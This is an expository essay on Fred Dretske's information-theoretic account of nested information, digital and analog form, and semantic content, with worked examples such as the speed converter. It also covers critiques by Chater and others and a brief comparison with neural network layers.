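# Nested information, digital encoding and the most specific content of a signal

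## Signals, sources and nested information

A signal carries nested information when one fact it conveys guarantees another, so anyone who could learn the first from the signal could also learn the second. When a doorbell rings, a person in the kitchen can learn that the bell is ringing, that someone is pressing the button, and that there is a visitor at the door. A needle halfway along a fuel gauge carries the information that the tank is half full, and therefore also that it is not empty.

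The American philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), built a theory of knowledge, perception and belief on signals of this kind. Nesting posed a problem for the theory, because a ring or a needle carries many pieces of information, while a belief seems to have just one content. Dretske answered that the content of a state is the most specific information it carries, which he called information in digital form, and that recognising a thing means extracting a less specific piece of information from a richer signal. Trained neural networks, which recode their input layer by layer, look as if they might work in roughly this way. Whether they do depends a good deal on what "carries" and "nested" mean.

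A signal is any event, structure or state, such as a ring, a footprint or a burst of firing in a nerve, that carries information about a source. The source is the thing or situation the information is about, together with the states it could be in.

### Amounts and messages

Dretske started from the mathematical theory of communication, which Claude Shannon published in 1948 and which measures amounts of information. When a source turns out to be in a state that had probability p, that outcome generates log2(1/p) bits, so less likely outcomes generate more. A fair coin toss generates 1 bit, and a throw of three on a fair die, which has probability 1/6, generates log2 6, or about 2.6 bits. Adams, in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, imagines ten applicants with equal chances of getting a job, nine from inside the company and one from outside. News that the outsider got the job carries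 about 3.3 bits, and news that an insider got it carries only 0.15.

The amount of information a message carries is different from its content, though. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, points out that one can average the amounts of information in two messages but not their contents, such as the news that one's grandmother has had a stroke and the news that one's daughter is getting married. He mainly took from Shannon the idea underlying the measure, that a signal carries information about a source to the extent that the signal depends lawfully on the source.

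Dretske's *Epistemology and Information* illustrates the gap between the two notions with an example. Eight employees draw lots for an unpleasant job, which generates log2 8 = 3 bits, and send their employer a memo with the loser's name on it. If they always write the true name, the memo carries all 3 bits. If they instead agree to spare Barbara by writing "Herman" whenever either Herman or Barbara loses, a memo with "Herman" on it leaves two equally likely candidates and so carries 2 bits, while a memo with any other name still carries 3. Communication theory gives the channel a figure of 2.75 bits, the average over all the memos the employees might send, although no individual memo carries that amount.

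Nor does the figure of 2 bits settle what the "Herman" memo is news of. "The lot fell on Herman or Barbara" is worth 2 bits, and so is "the lot fell on Herman or Nancy". If Herman really did lose the draw, both are true. But given the memo, the first is certain and the second has only an even chance. Dretske's definition of informational content turns on this difference, and it applies to the single signal, with no averaging:

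A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

A signal carries the information that s is F when the signal and k together make it certain that s is F, but k alone does not. Here s is an item at the source, F is a property, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. An example from Adams shows the role of k. Someone who knows that a politician comes from either Texas or Wyoming, and hears that he is not from Texas, gets the information that he is from Wyoming. A listener who does not know that those are the only two options does not get that information from the same words.

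On this definition, information is always true. If the tank is empty, no needle position carries the information that it is half full, even if the driver believes the gauge. Information also exists whether or not anyone picks it up, at least if the probabilities are objective, as Dretske took them to be. Tree rings carried information about the age of trees before anyone counted them.

The account rests on two premises. First, the probability must be exactly 1, so a memo that names the right person 99 times in 100 does not carry the information that this person lost the draw. Second, certain conditions count as fixed in calculating the probabilities. A spring in the gauge could snap, or a prankster could tamper with the leads, but these possibilities get no weight as long as the instrument is in fact sound. Dretske called such background facts channel conditions and admitted that which facts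 qualify is partly a pragmatic matter.

### How one piece of information nests in another

The information that t is G is nested in s's being F when s's being F carries the information that t is G. Here s and t may be the same thing or different things.

A signal that carries a piece of information also carries any information nested in it. Suppose the sound reaching the kitchen makes it certain that the bell is ringing, and the ringing makes it certain that someone is pressing the button. Then the sound makes it certain that someone is pressing the button. Dretske calls this the xerox principle, because a perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing of the original. The principle requires certainty at each link. If a probability of 0.9 were enough to carry information, two links at 0.91 each could leave the ends of the chain connected at about 0.83, so the information would be lost even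 though each link met the threshold.

In some cases the guarantee comes from logic or meaning. A signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, that it is a parallelogram, that it is not a circle, and that it is either a circle or a square. Dretske calls this analytic nesting. In other cases the guarantee comes from a law of nature. Water must contain oxygen atoms, so the information that a glass holds oxygen atoms is nested in the information that it holds water, even for a receiver who has never heard of atoms. The bell and the button also belong in this group, although the regularity connecting them is more local and lasts only as long as the wiring does.

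A coincidental correlation is not enough to nest one piece of information in another. Dretske supposes that all the spheres in some region are plastic by accident. A nerve signal can then carry the information that an object is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic, since nothing about being a sphere makes a thing plastic. For the same reason, a thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about the room it hangs in but not about the room next door, even if that room is also at 72°F.

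Nesting usually runs one way. The information that something is a square includes the information that it is a rectangle, but a rectangle need not be a square. Similarly, rust always contains oxygen, but so does air. If being F guarantees being G, then G is at least as probable as F, so the information that something is G amounts to at most as many bits. In *Sensation and Perception*, a chapter of Dretske (1981), a speedometer can show any of 100 equally likely whole-number speeds from 0 to 99 miles an hour. A reading of 43 carries about 6.6 bits. It also carries the nested information that the speed is between 25 and 49, which amounts to 2 bits because that range covers 25 of the 100 possibilities. Nesting can also run both ways. If a bell rings when and only when someone presses its button, each fact carries the information about the other, and both amount to the same number of bits.

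This is why Dretske says that a signal has no single informational content. Any piece of information it carries has others nested in it, and there is no obvious reason to call one of them the content and the rest by-products. A statement is different. When a guest says that he won't come to a party, his words mean only that, though his saying so may well carry the information that he speaks English or that he dislikes the host. His words would mean the same if he were lying, whereas information can't be false. Beliefs seem more like statements in this respect. A child can believe that there is water in a glass without believing anything about oxygen, but a signal that carries the information that there is water in the glass also carries the information that there is oxygen in it.

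### What a signal cannot add

The second half of the definition, P(s is F | k) < 1, limits nesting because a signal carries only what was not already certain. Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, gives the example of Jenny, who has her own pattern of knocks. For someone indoors, her knock carries the information that she has arrived. It does not carry that information for a housemate who has just watched her climb the stairs, because the housemate already knew.

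Entailment alone does not make one piece of information nest in another. Being square entails being rectangular, but if the receiver already knows that every tile in the box is a rectangle, a signal that this one is square does not carry the information that it is a rectangle. Mathematical truths are an extreme case. The fact that 3 is the cube root of 27 has probability 1 and so contains log2 1 = 0 bits. No signal carries it, although it follows logically from anything a signal could carry. Partly for this reason, Dretske restricted his theory to facts that could have been otherwise. A signal also carries no information about its channel conditions, so a fuel gauge's needle carries information about the fuel but none about whether the gauge's wiring is sound.

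The reach of this limit was disputed in the journal *Erkenntnis*. Knowledge is closed under known entailment if someone who knows that p, knows that p entails q, and believes q on that basis, thereby knows that q. Dretske denied that knowledge is closed. A visitor to the zoo can see that an animal is a zebra, and no zebra is a mule painted to look like one, yet he thought that looking does not put the visitor in a position to know that the animal is not a painted mule. Jäger argued that Dretske's own definition was inconsistent with this position. If the look of the animal makes it certain that it is a zebra, it also makes certain whatever follows from that. The definition also requires that the conclusion was less than certain beforehand, and Jäger thought that Dretske had conceded this by granting that nobody can know the sceptic's stories to be false. The sight of a hand would then carry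 the information that there is a material world, which Dretske held that nothing could carry. Dretske at first told Jäger that the argument was on target. Baumann (2006), in *Information, Closure, and Knowledge*, found a gap in it, since the fact that nobody can know something implies nothing about how probable it is. Besides, k consists of ordinary facts about the world, which already entail that there is a world, so the probability was 1 before the signal arrived. Replying in 2006, Dretske accepted that this defence was technically right, but he did not think it helped him much against the sceptic. He added that the xerox principle leads to closure only if a fact carries the information about everything it entails, which he denied.

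Both sides accept that if a fact is certain, everything it entails is certain too, but a signal that carries new information about the fact may not carry new information about everything it entails. Baumann's argument seems right about the material world and less clearly right about the mules. If the animal might have been a painted mule, a signal cannot carry the information that it is a zebra without ruling that out, so "not a painted mule" is nested in "zebra". If nobody counts painted mules among the possibilities, "not a painted mule" had probability 1 from the start, and no signal carries it. What information is nested therefore depends on the possibilities one starts with, which the definition does not specify. Philosophers still disagree about the larger question of closure. Mattingly (2023), in *The Information-Theoretic Account of Knowledge, Closure and the KK Thesis*, argues that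 Dretske's theory respects closure after all, but violates a different principle, that whoever knows something also knows that they know it.

### Networks and their layers

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, made up of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the list of a layer's activations is the input to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the final outputs are close to the desired ones.

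An image classifier is a network of this sort that assigns labels to pictures. A colour photograph 224 pixels square enters as about 150,000 numbers, and the last layer might output a thousand scores, one for each label. The label with the highest score is the classifier's answer. A language model predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand numbers long, called the hidden state. The model uses the latest token's hidden state at the last layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

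Researchers who study how a neural network processes its input often speak of features, which are directions or patterns in the network's activations that respond to some kind of input, such as curved edges in a picture or French in a text. To look for a feature, they may train a linear probe, a small separate classifier that uses a single weighted sum of one layer's activations to predict whether the input has some property. Training the probe does not change the network's own weights. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, that layer contains information about the property in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, though the network may not use it.

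Dretske's terms apply to all this once we specify the source. If the source is the input, meaning the pixels themselves, the requirement of certainty is easy to meet. A layer's activations depend only on the input and the weights, so with the weights as channel conditions, a given list of activations makes it certain that the input was one of those that produce that list. If the source is the scene in front of the camera, the requirement is much harder to meet. When a classifier sometimes labels a fox "dog", that label does not, strictly, carry the information that there is a dog in the scene. In either case, a later layer can't carry any information about the source that the layer before it lacked, because its activations depend on the source only through that layer's activations.

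A classifier might label a photograph of a white poodle on a lawn "dog". The information that the animal is a dog is nested in the information that it is a poodle, and the label carries no information about the lawn or the colour of the coat. Dretske held that a system which discards no information has recognised nothing, so on his account one would expect each layer of the classifier to pass on something less specific than it received. But the layers might instead keep nearly everything until the last step, and change only how easily a weighted sum can extract the information that the animal is a dog. Which do trained networks do?

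## Dretske's view that content is the most specific information

Whether the layers of a network convert information in Dretske's sense depends on what he meant by conversion. He was looking for a way to pick one content out of the many that a signal carries. Adams points out that these are endless, since a signal that makes it certain that s is F also makes it certain that s is F or G, whatever G may be. A needle that carries the information that the tank is half full therefore also carries the information that the tank is half full or leaking, though a driver who reads the gauge need not think this. Dretske could not leave the choice of content to whoever interprets the signal, because he wanted to explain what interpreting is and so could not take it for granted.

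Dretske chose the most specific piece of information as the signal's content. One clear reason for this choice is that all the other pieces follow from it, while it doesn't follow from any of them. Someone who knows only that the speed is between 25 and 49 can't work out that it is 43.

### Digital and analog form

Dretske took his terms from engineering and changed their meaning. Ordinarily, an analog device represents a quantity by something that varies continuously, as a speedometer's pointer does, and a digital device has separate states, like the warning light for oil pressure, which is either on or off. That distinction concerns quantities, such as speed or temperature. Dretske wanted one for facts, such as the fact that the temperature is over 100°, and he defined it in terms of nesting:

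A signal carries in digital form the information that s is F exactly when all the other information it carries about s is nested in s's being F.

The signal carries the information that s is F in analog form if it also carries information about s that s's being F does not guarantee.

Dretske's distinction between analog and digital depends only on whether the signal carries anything more specific than the information in question, not on the kind of device. Chater (1989), in *Information and Information Processing*, a thesis largely about Dretske, observes that there was an easier way to get from quantities to facts. One could say that a thermometer carries the information that it is 25° in analog form simply because thermometers are analog devices. Dretske's distinction also matches none of the seven older accounts of analog and digital that Chater discusses.

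Dretske illustrates the distinction with a cup of coffee. If someone says "The cup has coffee in it", the utterance carries that information in digital form, because a listener learns nothing more specific, such as how much coffee there is, how dark it is or how big the cup is. A photograph of the cup carries the same information in analog form, because anyone who can see from it that the cup has coffee in it can also see roughly how much, along with the cup's shape, size and colour.

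A picture of some facts has to be more specific than a statement of them. One can say that two things differ in size without saying which is larger, but one can't draw the difference without drawing one of them larger. Similarly, the sentence "the yellow ball is between the red one and the blue one" doesn't specify which ball is on the left, but a drawing of the three balls has to show this.

The words "about s" in Dretske's definition exclude information about anything other than s. When someone says that a cup has coffee in it, her utterance also carries information about her, for example that she speaks English, has noticed the coffee, or has a cold. None of this is nested in the cup's having coffee in it. If it counted, hardly any utterance would carry its message in digital form, and the contrast with the photograph would disappear. Chater doubts, however, that anyone can draw the line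 between what is about the cup and what isn't.

Every signal carries some information in digital form. Suppose a photograph carries the information that the cup is white and the information that it is full. Given the photograph, each of these has probability 1, so "white and full" also has probability 1. It was not certain beforehand, because "white" by itself was not. The photograph therefore carries the combined information too. If we combine everything the photograph carries about the cup in this way, we get a single piece of information in which all the rest is nested, and the photograph carries that piece in digital form.

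This argument depends on the requirement of certainty, and Dretske gave much the same point as one of his reasons for that requirement. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal that made it 0.91 probable that the cup is white and 0.91 probable that it is full would carry both pieces of information. But if the two facts are independent, the probability that the cup is both white and full is only about 0.83, so the signal would not carry the information that it is both. A signal might then carry many pieces of information about a thing and have no most specific one.

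Analog and digital are therefore two ways of carrying a piece of information, and one signal can carry information in both ways. A photograph carries "there is coffee in the cup" in analog form and its complete content in digital form. Stating that complete content would take an enormous sentence covering every detail in the picture. Aydede and Güzeldere (2005), who build on Dretske's theory in *Cognitive Architecture, Concepts, and Introspection*, describe such a sentence for a colour picture of a cube. It would be a long string of clauses about the cube's size, texture and orientation, its position relative to other things, the lighting, and the exact shades across its surface. Much shorter pieces of information are nested in this content, such as that the object is a cube, has eight corners, or is dark. When people say what is in a picture, they nearly always mention these shorter pieces,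 which the picture carries in analog form.

A signal can have this enormous content without being a picture. Dretske imagines a buzzer that sounds when, and only when, the scene is exactly as a certain picture shows it. The buzz does not resemble the scene, but it carries in digital form all the information that the picture carries.

### Relabelling and recognising

Some early letter-reading programs came close to being such a buzzer. A template-matching program stores exact patterns, compares each input with them, and prints a label if it finds a perfect match. Dretske objected that the label carries all the information the input carried, so the program has only changed the information's physical form.

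Suppose the input is one of 26 letters, in one of 10 typefaces and one of 10 sizes, with all 2,600 patterns equally likely. Each input then carries log2 2,600, or about 11.3 bits. A program that gives each pattern its own label preserves all 11.3 bits. A program that recognises letters gives the same output for an A in any typeface and size, so its output carries only log2 26, or about 4.7 bits, and loses the other 6.6 bits about typeface and size.

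Both programs receive the information that the pattern is an A. This information arrives in analog form, nested in the information that the pattern is an A of a particular typeface and size. Only the second program's output carries it in digital form. In Dretske's view, a computer that could only pass on what it received would recognise nothing. It would be a sophisticated transducer, a device that turns one form of energy into another.

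The program converts the information into digital form by giving different A's the same label, whatever method of comparison it uses. A program that stored all 100 templates for the letter A and attached the same label to each would also convert the information into digital form, though it would fail on unfamiliar typefaces. Dretske's definitions concern the information a state carries, not how a system arrives at that state or how well it handles new cases.

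### The speed converter

Dretske's most detailed example is a device that signals to learner drivers when to change gear. Its first stage is the speedometer from the earlier example, with its 100 equally likely speeds. Its second stage is a converter that takes the speedometer's reading and sounds one of four tones, roughly one for each gear. A tone's probability, which determines how many bits it carries, is the share of the 100 speeds that trigger it.

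| Tone | Speeds (mph) | Number of speeds | Bits the tone carries | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0–14 | 15 | 2.74 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 15–24 | 10 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 25–49 | 25 | 2.00 | 4.64 |
| 4 (highest) | 50–99 | 50 | 1.00 | 5.64 |

The speedometer carries log2 100 = 6.64 bits at every speed (Dretske prints 6.65). Weighted by how often each one sounds, the tones carry an average of 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.10 × 3.32 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.50 × 1 = 1.74 bits, so converting the pointer reading into tones loses about 4.9 bits on average.

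Suppose the car is going at 43 miles an hour. The pointer carries the information that the speed is 43 in digital form, because it carries nothing more specific about the speed. It also carries the information that the speed is between 25 and 49, but in analog form, because this is nested in the speed's being 43. The converter then sounds the third tone. It would have sounded the same tone at 32, so nobody could tell from the tone that the speed is 43. The most specific information the tone carries about the speed is that it is between 25 and 49, so the tone carries this information in digital form. This information has passed from a state that carried it in analog form to one that carries it in digital form, a process called analog-to-digital conversion, or digitalisation.

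The example also shows how far Dretske had moved from the engineers' usage. Engineers would call a speedometer's pointer a standard case of analog representation, but for Dretske it carries its exact reading in digital form. He still calls the speedometer an analog representation, but only relative to the information the whole device is meant to deliver. For a driver who wants to know the exact speed, the pointer would already give that information in digital form.

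Dretske held that classification consists in this loss of information. A system classifies 32 and 43 as the same sort of speed by responding to both in the same way, so its response can't carry the information which of the two it was. A system that responded differently to every speed would lose no information, but it wouldn't have grouped any speeds together. For a device whose output depends only on its input, treating different inputs alike is the same thing as losing information about the input. The claim that a system has classified nothing until it has lost information therefore needs no experimental support. But the claim applies to the response, and earlier stages need not all lose information too. In the speed converter, all the loss happens in the last step.

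Losing information is not enough for classification, however. A cheap tape recorder loses much of what reaches its microphone, but Dretske did not credit it with any concepts, because it loses information indiscriminately. The gear device keeps the differences between speeds that matter for changing gear and drops the others. It keeps less information than four tones could carry. If the tones covered four equal bands of 25 speeds, each would carry 2 bits, more than the actual average of 1.74, but they would sound at the wrong moments for changing gear. How good a classification is depends on which information it keeps, and the number of bits doesn't show that.

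The device is also limited in another way. When the pointer stands at 32, it carries the information that the speed is between 30 and 35, again in analog form. No tone corresponds to that range, and the device can't learn to produce one. Dretske concluded that the device has no concept of a speed between 30 and 35, because it receives this information but has no way to extract it. He compared it with a child who sees a daffodil perfectly well but does not yet know what it is. He did not think that the device knows anything about speeds between 25 and 49 either. The tone for that range carries the information in digital form, but this is only one of the conditions for knowledge.

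### One content for one state

The first definition gives a state one digital content for each object that the state carries information about, so a state can have more than one. In an example of Chater's, someone cries out in dismay as a bridge collapses and a car on it falls into the river. The cry might carry the information that the bridge has collapsed and that the car has plunged into the river, but nothing more specific about either object. Both pieces of information are then in digital form. If we are trying to explain how a belief comes to have one content, we have two candidates and no way to choose between them.

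Dretske was aware of this. He put the words "about s" into the first definition because information that a signal carries about s in digital form may still be nested in information about something else. When he came to belief, later in the 1981 book, he dropped the restriction and defined what he called semantic content:

A structure S has the fact that t is F as its semantic content if and only if (a) S carries the information that t is F, and (b) S carries no other information, about t or anything else, in which the information that t is F is nested.

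Dretske also says that a structure carries its semantic content in completely digital form. If we picture the information in a signal as a set of nested shells, the semantic content is the outermost one.

The doorbell shows the difference between the two definitions. Suppose the bell rings only when someone presses the button, but sometimes fails to ring when someone does. The ringing then guarantees the pressing, but not the reverse. Under the first definition, the sound in the kitchen carries two pieces of information in digital form, that the bell is ringing and that someone is pressing the button, because one is about the bell and the other about the button. Under the second, the sound carries only the information about the bell in digital form, because the information about the button is nested in it.

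The second definition is also much harder to satisfy. Chater describes a lookout who waves a lamp when smugglers approach the coast. In a high wind, the lamp flickers. On a windy night, the lamp carries the information that smugglers are approaching, and nothing more specific about the smugglers, so it carries this in digital form. But it also carries the information that smugglers are approaching and there is a high wind. The information about the smugglers is nested in that, so it is not the lamp's semantic content. For a signal to have "smugglers are approaching" as its semantic content, it would have to be the same in any wind. Likewise, a brain state can have the content "there is coffee in the cup" only if it does not vary with the size of the cup, the time of day or anything else that this content leaves open. Chater also found that clause (b), read strictly, excludes too much, and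 he proposed a repair.

On the other hand, the demand fits what we expect of concepts. Aydede and Güzeldere identify the semantic content of a concept with the information it carries in digital form when someone applies it to a thing in front of them. When a person judges a shape to be an isosceles triangle, their state also carries the information that the shape has three sides and three corners. This information is nested in its being an isosceles triangle, so it is not what the person has judged the shape to be. The judgement also leaves out the triangle's size and position on the page, although the person can't see the triangle without seeing it as having some size and position. Aydede and Güzeldere think a state is conceptual in large part because it carries in digital form what the senses deliver mostly in analog form.

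Dretske thought that a state with semantic content is a belief only if that content helps to determine what the system does. Semantic content alone is not enough, since the visual experience of a passing truck has it too, although expressing it would take a very long sentence. When someone stops for petrol because she believes that the tank is almost empty, the content of her belief explains why she stops.

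### Three orders of intentionality

Dretske's main argument for identifying the content of a belief with the most specific information concerns intentionality, the property thoughts and words have of being about something. A common test for intentionality is to replace one description of a thing with another. Suppose a man is both the speaker's cousin and Susan's husband. If the cousin is tall, so is Susan's husband. But somebody can believe that the man is the speaker's cousin without believing that he is Susan's husband. So the content of a belief depends on how the belief presents a thing as well as on which thing it presents, and Dretske thought the same holds for the content of a signal.

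A state can have the content that something is F without having the content that it is G, even when the properties F and G are connected. Dretske distinguished three orders of intentionality by how close that connection can be. At the first order, everything that is F is also G, but only by coincidence, as when all the spheres in some region happen to be plastic. At the second, a law of nature connects the two, as it connects water with oxygen. At the third, the connection comes from meaning or logic, so nothing could be F without being G. For example, every square is a parallelogram, but a pupil who has never heard of parallelograms can believe that a figure is square without believing that it is a parallelogram. Beliefs have intentionality of all three orders.

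Plain information has only the first. A coincidence does not add to the information a signal carries, because that information depends on laws of nature. If it is a law that all A are B, and all B happen to be C, it does not follow that it is a law that all A are C. The signals in voltmeters, thermometers and radios have this much intentionality too. Dretske counted this in favour of his theory. Many philosophers had held that intentionality is the mark of the mental, and he had found some of it in ordinary instruments, so a theory of the mind would not have to explain how it arises from nothing.

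Nesting causes a problem at the second and third orders. A signal that carries the information about the water also carries the information about the oxygen, and one that carries the information about the square also carries the information about the parallelogram, as long as neither the oxygen nor the parallelogram was certain beforehand.

Semantic content is meant to solve this. Suppose a state has the semantic content that a certain figure is square. The state also carries the information that the figure is a parallelogram, but that information is nested in the information that it is square. Clause (b) excludes information nested in other information the state carries, so the state has the content that the figure is square but not the content that it is a parallelogram, which is what the third order requires. The argument for water and oxygen is the same, except that the nesting is due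 to a law of nature instead of geometry. Clause (b) applies whatever the reason for the nesting, so one definition covers both orders.

This seems to me to be the best argument for Dretske's view.

Dretske starts with a relation that holds between gauges and fuel tanks, and ranks the pieces of information in a signal by which are nested in which. These two things alone give him a content as selective as that of a belief, or if anything more selective. A single state can't have both "square" and "parallelogram" as its semantic content, so a person who believes that a shape is a square and also that it is a parallelogram must be in two states, and the "parallelogram" state must have lost more information than the "square" state.

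The argument works only where the nesting runs one way. Every triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles, and vice versa. A signal that carries one of these pieces of information therefore carries the other, and neither is more specific, yet a pupil can believe one without the other. Water and H2O raise the same difficulty. Dretske answered that beliefs can differ in structure. The belief that something is H2O contains the concepts of hydrogen and oxygen, while the belief that it is water does not. He counted two concepts as one if they have no parts and always carry the same information. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that what someone believes depends on the structure of the belief as well as on the most specific information.

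Ranking information also can't explain how beliefs can be false, because information is never false. Dretske therefore looked to the information that a type of state developed to carry, which a particular state of that type may fail to carry. *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990), a dissertation on Dretske and the philosopher Jerry Fodor, argues that even Dretske's later account of these information-carrying functions fails to derive the kind of intentionality that beliefs have from natural relations.

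## The objection that digital form depends on how a situation is described

Digital form and semantic content both depend on a ranking of the information in a signal, from less specific to more specific. Chater worked out this ranking in particular cases, partly with his colleague Jerry Seligman, and concluded that it depends on which states of the source and the signal one chooses to distinguish. He called such a choice an idealisation. It consists of a list of possible states for the source, another for the signal, and the facts about which states guarantee which. If the list for a tossed coin contains only heads and tails, a toss generates 1 bit. If it also contains the places on the floor where the coin could land, the same toss generates many more. In his view, a signal carries information in digital or analog form only relative to such a choice.

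### Repairing the definition of semantic content

Clause (b) of Dretske's definition excludes from the content of a signal any information nested in something else the signal carries. Chater noticed that this, read literally, excludes everything about the source. The sound in the kitchen makes it certain that the bell is ringing, so the information that the bell is ringing is nested in there being such a sound. But the signal also carries the information that there is such a sound, because this is trivially certain given the sound and wasn't certain beforehand. Clause (b) therefore excludes the ringing of the bell and, for the same reason, every other fact about the source, leaving only the content that there is a sound in the kitchen.

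Clause (b) sometimes leaves a signal with no content at all. Suppose someone shouts "Heads!" when and only when a coin lands heads. The coin's landing heads then guarantees the shout, so clause (b) excludes the shout as well.

Disregarding facts about the signal's own state would not fix this apparent oversight, because the trouble also arises between two facts about the source. In one example, two playing cards are propped against each other so that neither can stand alone, and an observer shouts "Left card up" as long as the left card is standing. The shout carries the information that the left card is up, and so also that the right card is up. Each fact guarantees the other, or in Chater's term, the two facts track each other. Each is therefore nested in the other, and clause (b) excludes both. It would also exclude both the fact that the triangle has three equal sides and the fact that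 it has three equal angles.

He compares this to calling a number in a list "big" only if no other number in the list is at least as large. If the highest number occurs twice, no number in the list is big. The problem disappears if a number is big when it is at least as large as all the others, because then both copies of the highest number are big. Chater repaired clause (b) in the same way, so that a piece of information is the content of a signal if everything else the signal carries is nested in it. This is Dretske's definition of digital form without the words "about s".

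The drawback is that a signal can have several contents, as long as they track one another. "Left card up" and "right card up" are now both contents of the shout. If Fred has bet on tails, the cry of "Heads!" has both the content that the coin landed heads and the content that Fred lost his bet. Someone who has never heard of Fred can believe the first without believing the second. Dretske could answer, as he did about water and H2O, that the two beliefs contain different concepts. But then the concepts distinguish the beliefs, and the ranking of information has not helped.

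The repaired definition is also very demanding. In Chater's formal version, the signal's own state counts among the things that must be nested in the content, so the signal and the content must each guarantee the other. Suppose the lookout on the coast, who waves his lamp when he sees something suspicious, sometimes dozes off. A waving lamp guarantees that something suspicious is happening, but something suspicious can happen without the lamp waving. The lamp therefore carries more specific information, that something suspicious is happening and the lookout is awake. "Something suspicious is happening" could be its content only if the lookout never slept. Few beliefs are tied that closely to the facts they concern, so the definition creates a problem for any theory that identifies what a person believes with the content of a signal in this sense.

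### What is about the cup

Dretske included the words "about s" in his definition of digital form to exclude extra information, such as that the lookout is awake, or that a woman who says "The cup has coffee in it" has a cold.

Seligman and Chater pointed out that her words carry a lot of unwanted information that does seem to be about the cup. They carry the information that she has noticed the cup and that someone is talking about it loudly. If she speaks on a Tuesday, 40 miles from Glasgow, they also carry the information that someone is talking about the cup on a Tuesday, 40 miles from Glasgow. The fact that the cup has coffee in it guarantees none of this, so her words seem to carry "the cup has coffee in it" in analog form, just as a photograph does.

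One could reply that being the topic of a loud remark is not really a fact about the cup, and restrict the definition to facts that are. But then no signal could carry the excluded facts in digital form, not even the sentence "Someone is talking about the cup loudly." Since Dretske thought that believing something requires a state that carries it in digital form, nobody could believe that someone was talking about the cup loudly.

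Allowing only plain physical facts, such as an object's weight or shape, doesn't help either. Suppose there is a black box on a table, and someone says "The black box is a tape recorder". If the box is recording, the words leave the tape inside it in a particular magnetic state, so they carry the information that the box contains a tape in that state. This is a physical fact about the box that doesn't follow from its being a tape recorder. The sentence therefore carries its message in analog form if the box is recording, and in digital form if it is off.

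Dretske has a reply to some of these cases. His précis describes the content of a signal as the condition at the source on which the signal depends. The state of the tape and the cup's being the topic of a loud remark both depend on the words, but the words don't depend on them. The formal definition ignores the direction of dependence, because a conditional probability can be 1 whether the signal is the cause or the effect, but Dretske could add a requirement about direction. This would deal with the tape recorder and the loud remark, but not with the speaker's having noticed the cup, since her words do depend on that. The objection therefore still stands, though fewer examples support it.

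Chater explains the contrast between statements and pictures without appealing to which information is about the cup. If we describe the woman's utterance as a precise pattern of sound, it carries information about her voice, her health and where she grew up. If we describe it only as a certain English sentence, it no longer carries the information that she has a cold, though it still carries the information that she speaks English. If we describe it only as an assertion that the cup has coffee in it, it no longer carries even the information that she speaks English. We can treat photographs the same way. If we sort photographs of cups into those that show coffee and those that don't, and describe each photograph only by its pile, a photograph in the first pile carries "the cup has coffee in it" in digital form.

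On this account, statements seem digital and pictures analog because people usually describe statements by what they assert and pictures by how they look. This is probably part of the explanation but can't be all of it, given Dretske's point that a picture has to be more specific than a statement of the same facts.

### The truthful poisoner

Chater's main example concerns Bill, a poisoner who always tells the truth. Bill has made coffee for a guest, who can't see into the cup on the table and doesn't know whether it is the fresh one or one that Bill drank from earlier. If there was poison in the cup, then either the cup is still full and the guest is about to collapse, or Bill has already emptied it and is about to collapse himself. Bill's voice falters in both cases. The guest asks whether there is coffee in the cup, and Bill says, in a faltering voice, that there is.

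When a person's reply carries the information that there is coffee in the cup, whether it does so in digital or analog form depends on how finely we divide the states of the cup and the possible replies.

| Possible states of the cup | Possible replies | Most specific information the reply carries about the cup | Form of "there is coffee in the cup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, dregs | Yes, no | There is coffee | Digital |
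| Poisoned coffee, plain coffee, poisoned dregs, plain dregs | Yes, no | There is coffee | Digital |
| Coffee, dregs | Faltering yes, steady yes, faltering no, steady no | There is coffee | Digital |
| Poisoned coffee, plain coffee, poisoned dregs, plain dregs | Faltering yes, steady yes, faltering no, steady no | There is poisoned coffee | Analog |

The information about the coffee is in analog form only if we distinguish both poisoned from unpoisoned cups and faltering from steady replies. If we ignore the poison, there is nothing more specific for the reply to carry, and if we ignore the tone of voice, the reply can't carry anything about the poison. The table would be the same if Bill handed over a snapshot of the cup instead of answering in words, provided the snapshot was blurred when his hands were shaking.

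A defender of Dretske might say that the table treats different signals as one. Bill's saying yes is one state of affairs and his saying yes in a faltering voice is another, so it's no surprise that these two signals carry different information. Leaving the poison off the list makes the list incomplete but doesn't remove the poison. On this view, only the last row describes the faltering reply correctly.

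This is a fair reply, but it would force Dretske to give up his own standard example. A real utterance has an exact pitch, length and loudness, and any of these may depend on something about the cup. If we have to include every such dependence, hardly any utterance will carry "there is coffee in the cup" in digital form. To avoid this, Dretske would have to ignore some features of the utterance or the cup, and justify ignoring those and not others.

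Chater calls the complete description, which includes every lawful dependence, the "one true" idealisation. He thinks Dretske assumed that there was one, although Dretske never discussed the matter. Chater argues that even if it existed, it would not give the results Dretske wanted, but he does not try to prove that it doesn't exist.

### Why digital form is everywhere

When all the information a signal carries is combined into one statement, the signal carries that statement in digital form. Chater proved that this holds even when only some facts count as relevant, however few. He replaced probabilities with logic, so that a signal carries whatever follows from it together with the background facts but not from the background facts alone.

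Suppose M basic statements count as relevant, each either true or false. Their truth table has 2^M rows, one for each combination of truth and falsehood. Each statement built from the basic ones with "and", "or" and "not" is true in some rows and false in the rest. With the two basic statements "there is coffee in the cup" and "there is poison in the cup", the table has four rows, and one can build 16 different statements, counting statements true in the same rows as one.

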